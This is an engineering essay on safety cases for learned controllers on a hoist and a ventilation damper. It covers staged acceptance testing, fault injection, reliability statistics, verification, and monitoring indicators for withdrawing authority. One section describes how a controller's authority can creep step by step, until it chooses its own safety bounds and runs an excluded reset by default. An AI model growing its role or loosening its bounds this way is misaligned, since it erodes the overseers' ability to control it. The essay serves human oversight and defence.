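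Suppose the hoist operator used to release the brake herself 55 times a day and knew how a badly stacked load sounded as it began to move. After the site installs the controller, she handles only trips and odd loads. The register may still list the same task for her, but she does it without the experience that made it manageable. Parasuraman and colleagues agree that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the disagreement is about whether a method for allocating functions can account for that change.

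The objection is convincing against a register that an engineer fills in once from a list of strengths. It matters less for exclusions meant to keep the interlock and the bounds independent of the controller, because those don't rely on comparing abilities. The site still has to study the job left to people. The NRC asks applicants to consider a person's functions both individually and together. If the duty technician were also the rescue leader, she would have to do both jobs at once when an accident tripped the interlock with someone in the shaft. Designers can't find every such problem in advance, so someone should watch the new arrangement in use and revise the entries.

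### Rare tasks and fading skill

Bainbridge (1983) writes in *Ironies of Automation* that when designers automate whatever they can, operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody could work out how to automate, and they may get little support for them. Operators are also expected to take over when the automation fails, which is when the process is hardest to control.

Physical skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks recent knowledge of the process, whereas operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what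 it was doing. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Good protections make the problem worse because they give technicians less practice. In the hoist's original estimate, 0.2 unsafe requests a year reached the interlock. Leaving aside false trips, a technician would reset it about once in five years, or about once in 15 years if three technicians shared the work equally. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation wouldn't have.

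Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how quickly skill fades on any particular equipment. But specialists still report the same difficulty. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* warns that people can become less aware when they rarely intervene, and that long quiet periods can end in sudden spikes in mental demand.

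### How the controller's role grows

A site can automate an excluded function through a series of changes that each look like a minor convenience. Suppose the controller begins by listing likely causes of an interlock trip. The site then adds a remote reset button beside the list to save the technician a walk. Next, the controller prepares the reset and the technician approves it. Finally, the reset happens after 60 seconds unless she objects. In NUREG-0711's terms, the function has gone from manual control to operation by exception.

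The damper's bounds could drift in the same way without any new wiring. Suppose the controller's monthly report begins to suggest a position for the stop, and each winter the engineer lowers the steel block by five points to match, because nothing went wrong the year before. The controller is then choosing the bound, even though the engineer still moves the block. After three winters the stop has gone from 30% to 15%, and vapour settles at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, which is still below the site limit. But the vapour release now needs to rise by only a quarter to reach that limit, whereas at 30% it could rise to two and a half times its normal rate.

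These sequences are invented, but real systems face the same pressure. Boeing more than quadrupled MCAS's limit during development without reclassifying the hazard, and most of Claude Code's users had at some point loosened its permission checks. Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed change with the entry the approver originally signed, because comparing it with last year's version will nearly always show only a small change.

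### Drills and reviews

Each entry should specify who practises the function, how often, and what counts as a pass. Bridges and colleagues calculated that monthly practice makes errors much less likely than yearly practice, so an annual refresher is probably not enough for a task as rare as the reset.

For the reset, a supervisor could plant a fault, such as a bent gate lever, while the hoist is unloaded and ask the technician to find it. Some drills should use a fault that she can't repair, so that the correct response is to leave the hoist stopped. Otherwise the drills mainly teach her to press the button.

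Rescue teams should practise on the hoist itself, out of hours, with the hand lever, a test load and a dummy. Bainbridge notes that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one, and the hoist is the most realistic simulator available. For the damper, the ventilation engineer could calculate the lowest acceptable opening from the vapour and airflow figures before reading the controller's report.

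Bainbridge also suggests a short period of manual control in every shift. On the hoist, the operator could make five of the day's 55 releases herself, with the interlock still in place. Because no drill can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, Bainbridge wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

The site should review the whole register at least once a year, and review an entry whenever someone changes the equipment, software or accounts that enforce it. The reviewer repeats the test of the barrier, checks that the responsible person still works there and has passed the drills, and watches how people actually do the task. The reviewer should also record how often they follow the controller's advice and how long they take to decide. If technicians have accepted the controller's diagnosis after every trip, the site could withhold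 it during the next few drills to see whether they can still find the fault. If they can't, the hoist should stay out of service after a real trip until someone qualified arrives.

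## Acceptance testing before the controller is given authority

An acceptance test has a pass criterion fixed in advance, which the controller must meet before it gains authority over equipment. Setting the criterion first matters because people are reluctant to fail a controller after a year's work on it, and they can usually find a reason to discount a bad result. The National Academies want a separate team to set the test requirements and collect the test data, partly so that the developers' blind spots don't carry over into the tests.

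### Eight stages, from simulation to full authority

With each stage, the controller encounters more real-world conditions, and more of its mistakes can affect people. The criteria below are examples for the hoist and the damper.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the controller behaves in rare and dangerous states | Whether the real equipment behaves like the simulator | No unsafe request in 2,995 trials that start with a gate half closed |
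| Hardware in the loop: the real computers and interlock, connected to a simulated hoist | Delays, crashes and faulty signals between devices | The effects of worn brakes and dirty sensors | Power to the brake coil drops within 0.2 seconds of every injected fault |
| Factory test | Whether the maker built the equipment as designed | Mistakes in installation | Each open contact keeps the brake on in ten tests out of ten |
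| Site test | Whether the installed wiring, sensors and ducts work | Rare events and other seasons | With the damper against its stop, airflow is at least 600 m³/h and vapour at floor level stays below 0.25% |
| Silent running: the controller receives live readings, but its requests go only to a log | What it would request in real conditions | What would happen if the equipment obeyed | No unsafe request in 2,995 in a row |
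| Advice to operators | Whether operators understand the advice and reject it when it is bad | How the controller performs without a person filtering its output | Operators reject 29 planted pieces of bad advice out of 29 |
| Limited authority | How the equipment responds to the controller's actions | Behaviour outside the limited range | In three months with the damper at least 60% open, vapour never passes 0.1% and no request trips the interlock |
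| Full authority within the bounds | How often the check refuses requests over the long run | How the controller will handle events that haven't happened yet | In the first year, refusals per 1,000 requests are no higher than in the previous stage |

A controller that fails a stage goes back to an earlier one. This includes the full-authority stage, so the site has to keep the old controller in working order.

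Simulation is the only stage where testers can safely create thousands of dangerous situations, but random simulation rarely produces them. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then adjusting the measured failure rate to match their real frequency. Suppose a gate is moving during 1 in 1,000 of the hoist's real requests. Testers simulate 10,000 requests with a gate moving in half of them, and ten requests are unsafe, all with a moving gate. The unsafe rate with a moving gate is therefore 10 in 5,000, and multiplying by 1 in 1,000 gives an overall rate of two in a million. Random simulation would need about 500,000 requests to find one unsafe request.

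The method can find failures efficiently. In a runway-detection example that Dietterich reports, 57.2% of the deliberately chosen cases exposed failures, compared with 0.6% of randomly chosen ones. But the corrected estimate depends on how accurate the simulator and the assumed frequency of moving gates are. If gates move during 1 request in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.

### What silent running misses

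In silent running, the learned controller works with real sensors and real people, but it can't hurt anyone because its requests are logged and not carried out. The main weakness is that the equipment never responds to the controller. Suppose the existing controller holds a damper 60% open all day. The air is clean, so every five minutes the learned controller requests to close the damper by ten percentage points. Each request is harmless when the damper is 60% open. Because the damper never moves, the log can't show whether the learned controller would have stopped at 30% or continued until the damper was shut.

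Someone also has to decide which of the logged requests were unsafe. On the hoist, separate gate and motor sensors can show this for each request. This is harder when a decision changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a checker in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the checker allows the movement, later recordings may show whether it was safe. If the car brakes instead, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use the readings from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened, usually by simulation, so the answer depends on their simulator. The engineers of the damper controller face the same problem with most of its logged requests.

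The log needs enough detail to distinguish between types of error. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a checker makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor couldn't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The hoist's log should therefore store the software version, the readings, the request, the check's answer and the type of any error.

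### Giving authority in steps

Some uncertainty will remain after silent running and advice. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem that only large-scale use can resolve this uncertainty, but the uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. Limiting the controller's authority lets use begin despite the uncertainty because it makes early mistakes less harmful. The ventilation engineer could first set the damper's mechanical stop at 60%, where vapour settles at 0.05%, then lower it to 45% and finally to 30%.

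Bishop and colleagues call a formal version of this "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, each step in deployment depends on a cautious prediction that the system will operate safely for a limited period, and the prediction improves as safe operation accumulates. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider some such practice inevitable because very high safety claims always have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. On a goods hoist, the first steps could use empty lifts with nobody near the shaft, but passenger lifts and aircraft have fewer harmless first steps.

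### Testing the whole arrangement with deliberate faults

Months of safe running can leave the protections untested, so engineers should temporarily replace the controller with a test program that sends whatever requests they choose. They should also create faults in the rest of the equipment.

| Event | How testers cause it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bound request | The program requests closing the damper by 15 points | The check reduces the movement to 10 |
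| Repeated requests | The program requests closure every second for three hours | The check admits at most one request every five minutes, and the plate stops at 30% |
| Frozen sensor | Technicians hold the check's vapour reading at 0.1% and feed test gas to the separate detector | The detector opens the damper |
| False sensor | Technicians make one of the hoist's two scales read 20% high | The release waits for the operator |
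| Lost communication | Technicians unplug the controller during a lift with no load | The request contact opens and the brake applies |
| Late output | The program delays a request by 30 seconds, and a technician opens a gate in the meantime | The check refuses the request |
| Fallback takeover | Technicians shut the damper and raise the check's vapour reading to 0.22% | The fallback opens the damper fully within two minutes |
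| Interlock conditions | Technicians open and close the gate, motor and request contacts in all eight combinations | The brake releases only when all three are closed |
| Refusal by the operator | The operator refuses a load, and the program requests a shorter lift of the same load | The new request also waits for approval |

One protection can hide the failure of another. If the runtime check refuses a release because a gate is open, the test provides no evidence about the interlock. Testers therefore have to make the check admit every request before they test the interlock, then restore the check and prove they have done so. They should also open each contact during a lift, because a contact can block a start and still fail to stop a movement. On a hoist with four gates, they have to test each gate separately.

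The late request is easy to overlook because it was correct when the controller calculated it. The gates were shut then, but they had opened by the time the request arrived. The check should reject the request both because it is too old and because the current readings show an open gate. Testers should confirm separately that each reason leads to rejection.

Faults can also coincide. The nine events in the table make 36 pairs, which is few enough to test on a hoist. Larger systems have far too many combinations to test them all, but testers can use the hazard analysis to identify the pairs that matter most, such as a frozen vapour sensor during a spill.

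Tests for design and wiring mistakes need only a few repetitions because a wrongly connected contact fails every time. Tests of the trained model need far more because its mistakes may be rare and have no obvious cause.

### Why the site matters more for a learned controller

A conventional controller also has to suit its site, but an engineer can read its rule, such as "open the damper when vapour passes 0.2%", and predict how it will behave in a different building. A learned controller has no such rule to read, so a change that looks trivial to an engineer may greatly affect its behaviour.

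The National Academies describe three ways training can differ from use. The training data may leave out some of the conditions at the site. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the real equipment. Or the mix of situations may change, so that cases that were rare in training become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with different patients. For the hoist, the equivalent could be moving from a warehouse that handles boxes to one that handles drums.

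According to Dietterich, learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If a site usually operates in conditions that the data covered poorly, there is no limit to how large or serious the errors can be. A controller that tested extremely well can therefore still perform badly on its first day at a new site.

Learned models also pick up accidental patterns. The National Academies give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A damper controller could learn that vapour rises when the lights are on, because that is when people open the solvent drums. It would then work well until somebody opened a drum with the lights off. Testers can look for such patterns by changing an input that shouldn't matter, here the lights, and checking whether the request changes.

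Evidence from another site helps less than people expect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality. The assessor is 80% confident that the car is at least as safe in a second city as in the first. In one case, the car still needs another 69 million fatality-free miles in the second city to support a claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers there, because the remaining 20% doubt cancels most of the benefit of the first city's record.

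### How many safe requests are enough?

Suppose the controller's true rate of unsafe requests is *p*. The chance that one request is safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* that the rate is below *p* choose *n* so that a controller with rate *p* would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

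*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

| Rate to rule out | Safe requests needed in a row | Time on the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 55 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 18 months |
| 1 in 200,000 | About 599,000 | About 30 years |

The last rate is the one that kept demands on the hoist's interlock to 0.1 a year. No site will test a controller for 30 years before using it, so silent running alone can't establish that rate.

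A good controller can also fail the test. A controller with a true rate of 1 unsafe request in 10,000, ten times better than the target of 1 in 1,000, has a 26% chance of making at least one in 2,995 requests and so failing. Staff at the site will then be tempted to make a small change and repeat the test. But a controller with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time, so over 14 attempts it has about an even chance of passing at least once. The test record should therefore include every failed attempt.

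The first of the formula's three assumptions is that the trials are independent. Suppose the controller makes 20 unsafe requests a year, but all on one afternoon, when a gate sensor slips. Its average rate is still 1 in 1,000. But a 55-day test has an 85% chance of missing that afternoon, so the controller would pass 85% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if unsafe requests were independent. Running more requests in weeks when the sensor stays in place wouldn't help, so the test has to include slipped sensors.

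The trials must also represent later use. Results from July may be weak evidence of performance in January, when the hoist is colder and the loads are different. The model must also stay frozen throughout the test. If the developers retrain it on day 40, the results from the first 39 days are evidence about a different controller.

### What conservative Bayesian methods add

The formula gives the probability that an unsafe controller would pass, not the probability that the controller is safe. To calculate the probability that it is safe, an assessor needs a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test) and updates it with the results.

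A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the chance that the next *m* requests will be safe after *n* safe requests is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). After 2,995 safe requests, the chance of a safe day of 55 releases is about 98%, but the chance of a safe year is 13%.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the uniform prior, though it looks neutral, adds unjustified assumptions and can be dangerously optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what she has evidence for, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges. The method then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit her statements.

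*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how much extra testing this caution requires. To be 99% confident that software will handle its next 46 demands, a little less than a day's work for the hoist, an assessor using the uniform prior needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. With the conservative method, she needs between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where she divides the ranges, even though her statements agree with the uniform prior. On the hoist, this would lengthen testing from 12 weeks to about two years.

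After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 for the uniform prior and to between 52,320 and 62,567 for the conservative method. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix made no difference is more conservative than restarting the count after the fix.

The method is more useful when the assessor has other strong evidence. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, from analysis of the design, that the controller can't make an unsafe request, and assumes nothing about how often it would make one otherwise. Before testing, the worst-case chance of a safe year is 90%. After 2,995 safe requests it is about 93%, compared with 13% under a uniform prior. The 55 days of testing added only three percentage points, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the evidence for the 90%. A single unsafe request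 would prove that the controller can make them, and the worst-case chance would drop to zero.

These calculations still treat the requests as independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that aren't independent. However, no choice of prior can make tests run in July representative of conditions in January.

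### Do such numbers mislead?

The experts who discussed the robotic glovebox thought that giving its AI a reliability number could encourage the wrong behaviour. There is a good case for this view, because the number looks precise and the assumptions behind it are easy to forget. A figure such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence" may remain in a safety case long after the site has changed its loads. The National Academies also point out that tests of a system's ability to detect unfamiliar situations depend on the test cases being typical of future surprises, which nobody can check before deployment.

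However, refusing to use numbers also causes problems. The hoist's interlock can't be sized without a rough estimate of how often it will face a demand, and if nobody estimates that rate, the designer will assume one without saying so. The formula also makes weak claims easy to expose. A supplier who claims 1 unsafe request in 200,000 after two months of testing has less than 1% of the evidence needed to support that claim, and an assessor can show this without knowing anything about neural networks.

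A failed test is strong evidence against the controller, because even one unsafe request in 2,995 is an observed failure, but a passed test supports the claimed rate only in the conditions the test covered. The hoist's safety case can report the result and use it to plan maintenance, and still calculate the risk of an accident as if the controller did much worse. If that risk is unacceptable, the site needs a better interlock rather than a longer test.

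### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks one situation at a time, whereas formal verification can cover every situation in a range. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. For the damper, the engineer might specify that the controller must never request closure when vapour is between 0.2% and 1%, whatever the damper's position.

Many verification tools work by passing a whole range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Calculating the exact set of outputs is often too slow, so the tool calculates a slightly larger region that is certain to contain them all. If that region contains no forbidden output, the tool has proved the property. If it does, either the controller is unsafe or the region was too large, so the tool splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again. It may also search for a counterexample, a specific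 input that breaks the rule. If time runs out first, the tool returns "unknown".

Researchers compare these tools each year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. That large penalty suits safety work, where a false proof is much worse than no answer.

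These problems concern a network on its own, but a controller's output changes the equipment, which changes the controller's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition on this harder problem, in which four tools were applied to 12 simulated systems, each with a neural-network controller.

| Simulated system | Property | Result |
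|---|---|---|
| Car following another | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | Reaches a set height and stays near it, over 5 seconds | One tool proved it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes. A third couldn't decide |
| Aeroplane | Stays within limits on sideways position and tilt for 2 seconds | Three tools found that it doesn't |
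| Spacecraft docking | Stays below a speed limit that tightens near the target, for 40 seconds | No tool could prove or disprove it |

The results were about the same as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Their small size is discouraging for a self-driving car but not for a damper controller, which might need only a few inputs and a few dozen neurons. The training method can also make verification faster. One tool took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation controller after ordinary training, and just over two seconds to verify a version trained on ranges of states instead of single points.

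A proof covers only the mathematical model of the equipment, the range of starting states and the period that the engineer chose. If the damper's model assumes that 0.6 m³/h of vapour enters the store, the proof doesn't apply during a spill. The result can also depend on how often the controller updates its output. Three of four tools proved that a controller kept a pendulum within its limits with updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth assumed continuous updates and found a violation. The proof for the hoist or damper therefore has to use the real update interval, and the late-output test has to confirm it.

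Verification is the best available evidence for a claim such as "90% confidence that the controller can't make an unsafe request". The other 10% allows for false sensor readings, a wrong model of the equipment and errors in the verification tool.

### SAFE-RL: a list of questions for developers

Tests and proofs cover only what someone thought to check. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) offer a framework called SAFE-RL for identifying what to check. Its hierarchy resembles a GSN diagram, with three goals at the top: readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. Below them are 17 questions, such as whether the system can detect states outside its training. Developers must support every answer with evidence or an explanation. Dearstyne and colleagues prefer questions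 to claims because writers of ordinary safety cases may look mainly for evidence that supports their claims.

Three specialists, two of them co-authors, applied SAFE-RL to their own projects. In the first, small drones were learning to avoid obstacles and keep their distance from other drones. In the second, small drones were learning to save battery power and choose routes. The third involved small ground vehicles, although the paper's abstract describes all three projects as drone applications.

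The specialist on obstacle avoidance answered with a way to measure how far each new reading lies from the training data, and limits that trigger an alert. The specialist on routes admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. The framework is valuable because it can reveal a gap like this before the drone flies. Its main weakness is that an answer can rest on an assumption instead of evidence, and the paper reports no tests of any of the drones' safeguards. A site could use SAFE-RL to plan its acceptance tests, but it would still have to run them.

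### From advice to control in working plants

Google's data centres went through several of these stages. From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao described the next stage in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the AI chose new settings and sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. The AI discarded actions when its confidence was low, and its designers restricted it to a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

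Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months as the system gathered more data, so the model was changing during that time. The system requests a new setting every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If one unchanged model had made all those requests and none had been unsafe, they would support a claim that fewer than 1 request in 35,000 is unsafe, but the count would have to restart with each new version of the model.

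Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later worked with the equipment company Trane to test reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial facilities. They report energy savings of about 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). These were live trials with real constraints on temperature and equipment, but the figures, like Google's, measure energy saved and not the rate of unsafe requests.

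In early 2022, Yokogawa and the materials company JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in 2023, after about a year of use. The full year was important because it included both summer and winter. Yokogawa reported that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. By the formula for failure-free trials, 35 days (840 hours) without a dangerous event would show with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than once every 280 hours, or about 12 days.

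In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its learned controllers were working at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acceptance tests for such a plant have to run the controllers together, because controllers that are stable on their own can react to each other's changes and make the process oscillate.

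## Keeping the safety case valid when the model, the plant or the bounds change

A controller's acceptance tests apply to one model, one set of sensors, a brake lining of a certain thickness and a particular group of operators, and all of these will change. Engineers plan some changes, such as retraining the model, and can review the safety case before making them. Other changes, such as brake lining wear, happen without anyone requesting or approving them, so the site also has to look for these.

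### Which claims each change reopens

Reopening a claim means not relying on it until someone has confirmed that its evidence still applies.

| Change | Claims to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Unsafe requests are rare. The interlock faces no more demands than its designers assumed | Simulated trials that start with a gate half closed, then silent running and limited authority |
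| New sensors | The controller and the check get accurate readings. The interlock still has sensors of its own | Frozen-sensor and false-sensor tests, and silent running with the new readings |
| Worn equipment | The bounds leave enough margin. The check acts early enough | The brake's stopping distance, the damper's opening time, and airflow with the damper against its stop |
| Different materials or loads | The bounds are right. Earlier tests represent present use | Vapour at floor level, a brake test with the heaviest new load, and silent running with the new loads |
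| Altered bounds | The bounds are right. The controller can't change them | Out-of-bound and repeated requests, and measurements with the equipment at its new limit |
| New fallback | The fallback can recover from every state that the check permits | Takeovers from the edge of the permitted states, with the slowest expected response |
| Fewer operators | Operators refuse unsafe requests. Someone is free to perform each non-automated function | Planted requests at the new workload, and a rescue drill with the smallest shift |

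Staff cuts are easy to miss because the equipment stays the same. If a site goes from three technicians to one, the same person now tests both gate contacts and may make the same mistake on each.

A change to one part can also invalidate the evidence about another. Suppose the solvent store gets a new vapour sensor that takes a minute longer to respond. With the damper shut, vapour rises by 0.01 percentage points in that minute, so the check should now hand over to the fallback at 0.21% instead of 0.22%. For this reason, *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that update themselves, recommends assessing the model, its sensor processing, the monitor and the backup controller together. The survey's list of checks for each kind of change is its own synthesis, so it is expert advice rather than a test result.

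When KnowBody, one system in the survey, changes its estimate of the robot's body, it suspends each rule that depends on that estimate until the rule passes a new check. A site can do the same on paper by listing the parts that each claim depends on, so that a technician who replaces a part can find the claims to suspend and recheck.

### Why retraining needs review behind a sound check

The bound that Wan and colleagues proved for the runtime check still holds when the model changes. But if the check is faulty, how much the interlock has to intervene depends on the model.

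Suppose faults in the hoist's check let through 1 unsafe request in 100. The old model made 20 unsafe requests a year, so the interlock received one demand every five years. If a retrained model made 200 a year, the interlock would receive two demands a year. By King's formula, unsafe releases would increase from about one every 600 years to about one every 90 years. The interlock would also move from low-demand to high-demand mode, where its failure rate is only in the SIL 1 range.

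People watching the hoist might not notice any of this, because the check would still refuse nearly all unsafe requests. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy, and want logs to separate what the controller proposed from what the equipment did. The operator would notice the extra work, because every refusal sends the next request for that load to her for approval. With more requests to review, she may no longer catch bad ones at the rate previously measured.

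### Monitoring the assumptions

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, connects monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while all of its indicators stay within their thresholds.

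Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as a brake release with a gate open. Leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. They would be nearly useless on the hoist because decades could pass between unsafe releases.

| Measurement | Assumption it tests | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
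| Unsafe requests that the check refuses | The controller makes about 20 a year | Nine in two months |
| Interlock trips | The check stops unsafe requests | One |
| Operator overrides | The equipment detects most dangers without her | Twice the rate in the trials |
| Time outside tested conditions | The tests represent present use | 1% of lifts heavier than any tested load |
| Prediction error | The check's model of the equipment is accurate | Measured vapour 0.02 percentage points above the prediction for an hour |

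Underwriters Laboratories, which developed the standard, states that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk, so each site has to choose and justify its own thresholds.

Prediction error can reveal a problem well before it becomes dangerous. With the damper against its stop at 30%, the check's model predicts that vapour will settle at 0.1%. If it settles at 0.13% instead, either vapour is entering 30% faster than the model assumes, or the airflow has dropped from 600 to about 460 m³/h. An airflow meter would show which. Vapour is still well below the site limit, so the engineers have time to find the cause.

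Staff will be tempted to raise a threshold that keeps causing extra work. According to Zhou and colleagues, raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. Changing a threshold should therefore require the same approval as changing a bound.

The indicators can be inadequate, so Ratiu and colleagues propose a second set of measurements to test them. One detects a loss that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another detects new violations arriving before the engineers have finished analysing the last ones, which shows that they are overloaded. A third detects violations that continue after the response that should have ended them. The proposal is reasonable, but they call it an initial step and have not yet validated it.

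### Nine unsafe requests in two months

Suppose the hoist's safety case assumes 20 unsafe requests a year. In two months the site should expect 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3. The actual number will vary by chance, and if unsafe requests occur independently at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution describes how much. With an expected count of μ, the probability of exactly *k* is

μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ *k*!

The probabilities of zero to eight add up to 99.3%, so nine or more would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. A site that counts nine should investigate the assumption.

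| Unsafe requests in two months | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 20 a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 5% |
| 8 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.7% |

Nine events in two months is a rate of 54 a year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 100.

A threshold of nine causes few false alarms but often misses real changes. A site that counts every two months would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the true rate doubled to 40 a year, each count would have only a 23% chance of reaching nine, and the site would have about a 21% chance of missing the change for a whole year. A lower threshold, such as seven, could trigger a review of the logs without restricting the controller.

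The expected count also has to scale with the number of requests. If the hoist controller made twice as many requests as usual, the site should expect 6.7 unsafe ones, and nine would not be unusual. If all nine came on one afternoon, they would violate the assumption that unsafe requests are independent, and would probably have a single cause, such as a slipped gate sensor.

A very low count also deserves attention. At the assumed rate, the chance of seeing no unsafe requests is less than 4% over two months and about 0.1% over four. Such a low count may mean that the controller has improved or that the check has stopped recording its refusals.

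### Reducing or withdrawing the controller's authority

The site should decide on its response in advance, because goods will be waiting to go up when the ninth unsafe request arrives. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the possible responses for a fleet of vehicles under UL 4600 include lowering their speeds, limiting where they may drive and grounding them all. A single hoist or damper needs fewer levels of response.

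| Response | When to use it | Hoist | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced authority | The check refused every unsafe request, and the cause is unknown | Light loads only, with nobody near the shaft | The stop goes back to 60% |
| Fallback | The cause is in the model or its sensors, or nobody finds it within two weeks | The operator releases the brake with her own controls | The plate stays fully open |
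| Suspension | The interlock tripped, or the fault may affect the check, the interlock or the fallback | The brake stays on | The plate stays fully open and nobody opens a solvent drum |

If the check refused all nine requests, the controller would keep some authority while engineers looked for the cause. If one of the nine had tripped the interlock, the hoist would stop. Withdrawing authority from the damper controller is easier because the store only loses heat. People will want the hoist running again, so whoever decides whether to restart it shouldn't also be responsible for deliveries.

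An increase from 20 to 54 unsafe requests a year hardly changes the accident rate in the interlock calculation that gives the check no credit, because the interlock's own failures already limit the rate. The investigation is still necessary because the calculation assumes that unsafe requests and interlock failures have separate causes. If a bent gate post caused the nine requests, it may also have moved the interlock's gate contact.

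Zhou and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by comparing a fixed version of a system with an updated one. The site could run the previous model silently beside the current one. If both begin to make unsafe requests, the hoist or its loads have probably changed. If only the current model does, the retraining is the more likely cause.

Before the controller regains authority, it should repeat the acceptance tests that the cause of the unsafe requests has put in doubt. If nobody finds a cause, it should start again from silent running. A quiet period isn't enough, because at a true rate of 54 unsafe requests a year, the hoist would still have about a one in eight chance of going two weeks without one.

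### Version control and rollback

A locked model doesn't change while in service, so its past behaviour is relevant to its future behaviour as long as the equipment and its use stay the same. A locked damper controller can still become unsafe if the fan weakens.

The version record should include the training data, the check's code and limits, the sensor settings and the fallback as well as the model, because the site tested that combination. UL 4600 also calls for developers to link each indicator's data to the version that produced it, as Ratiu and colleagues describe. Suppose the site had installed a new hoist model halfway through the two months, and seven of the nine unsafe requests had come in the second month. The expected number for one month is 1.7, and seven or more would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the combined count,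 and it suggests that the new model is the cause.

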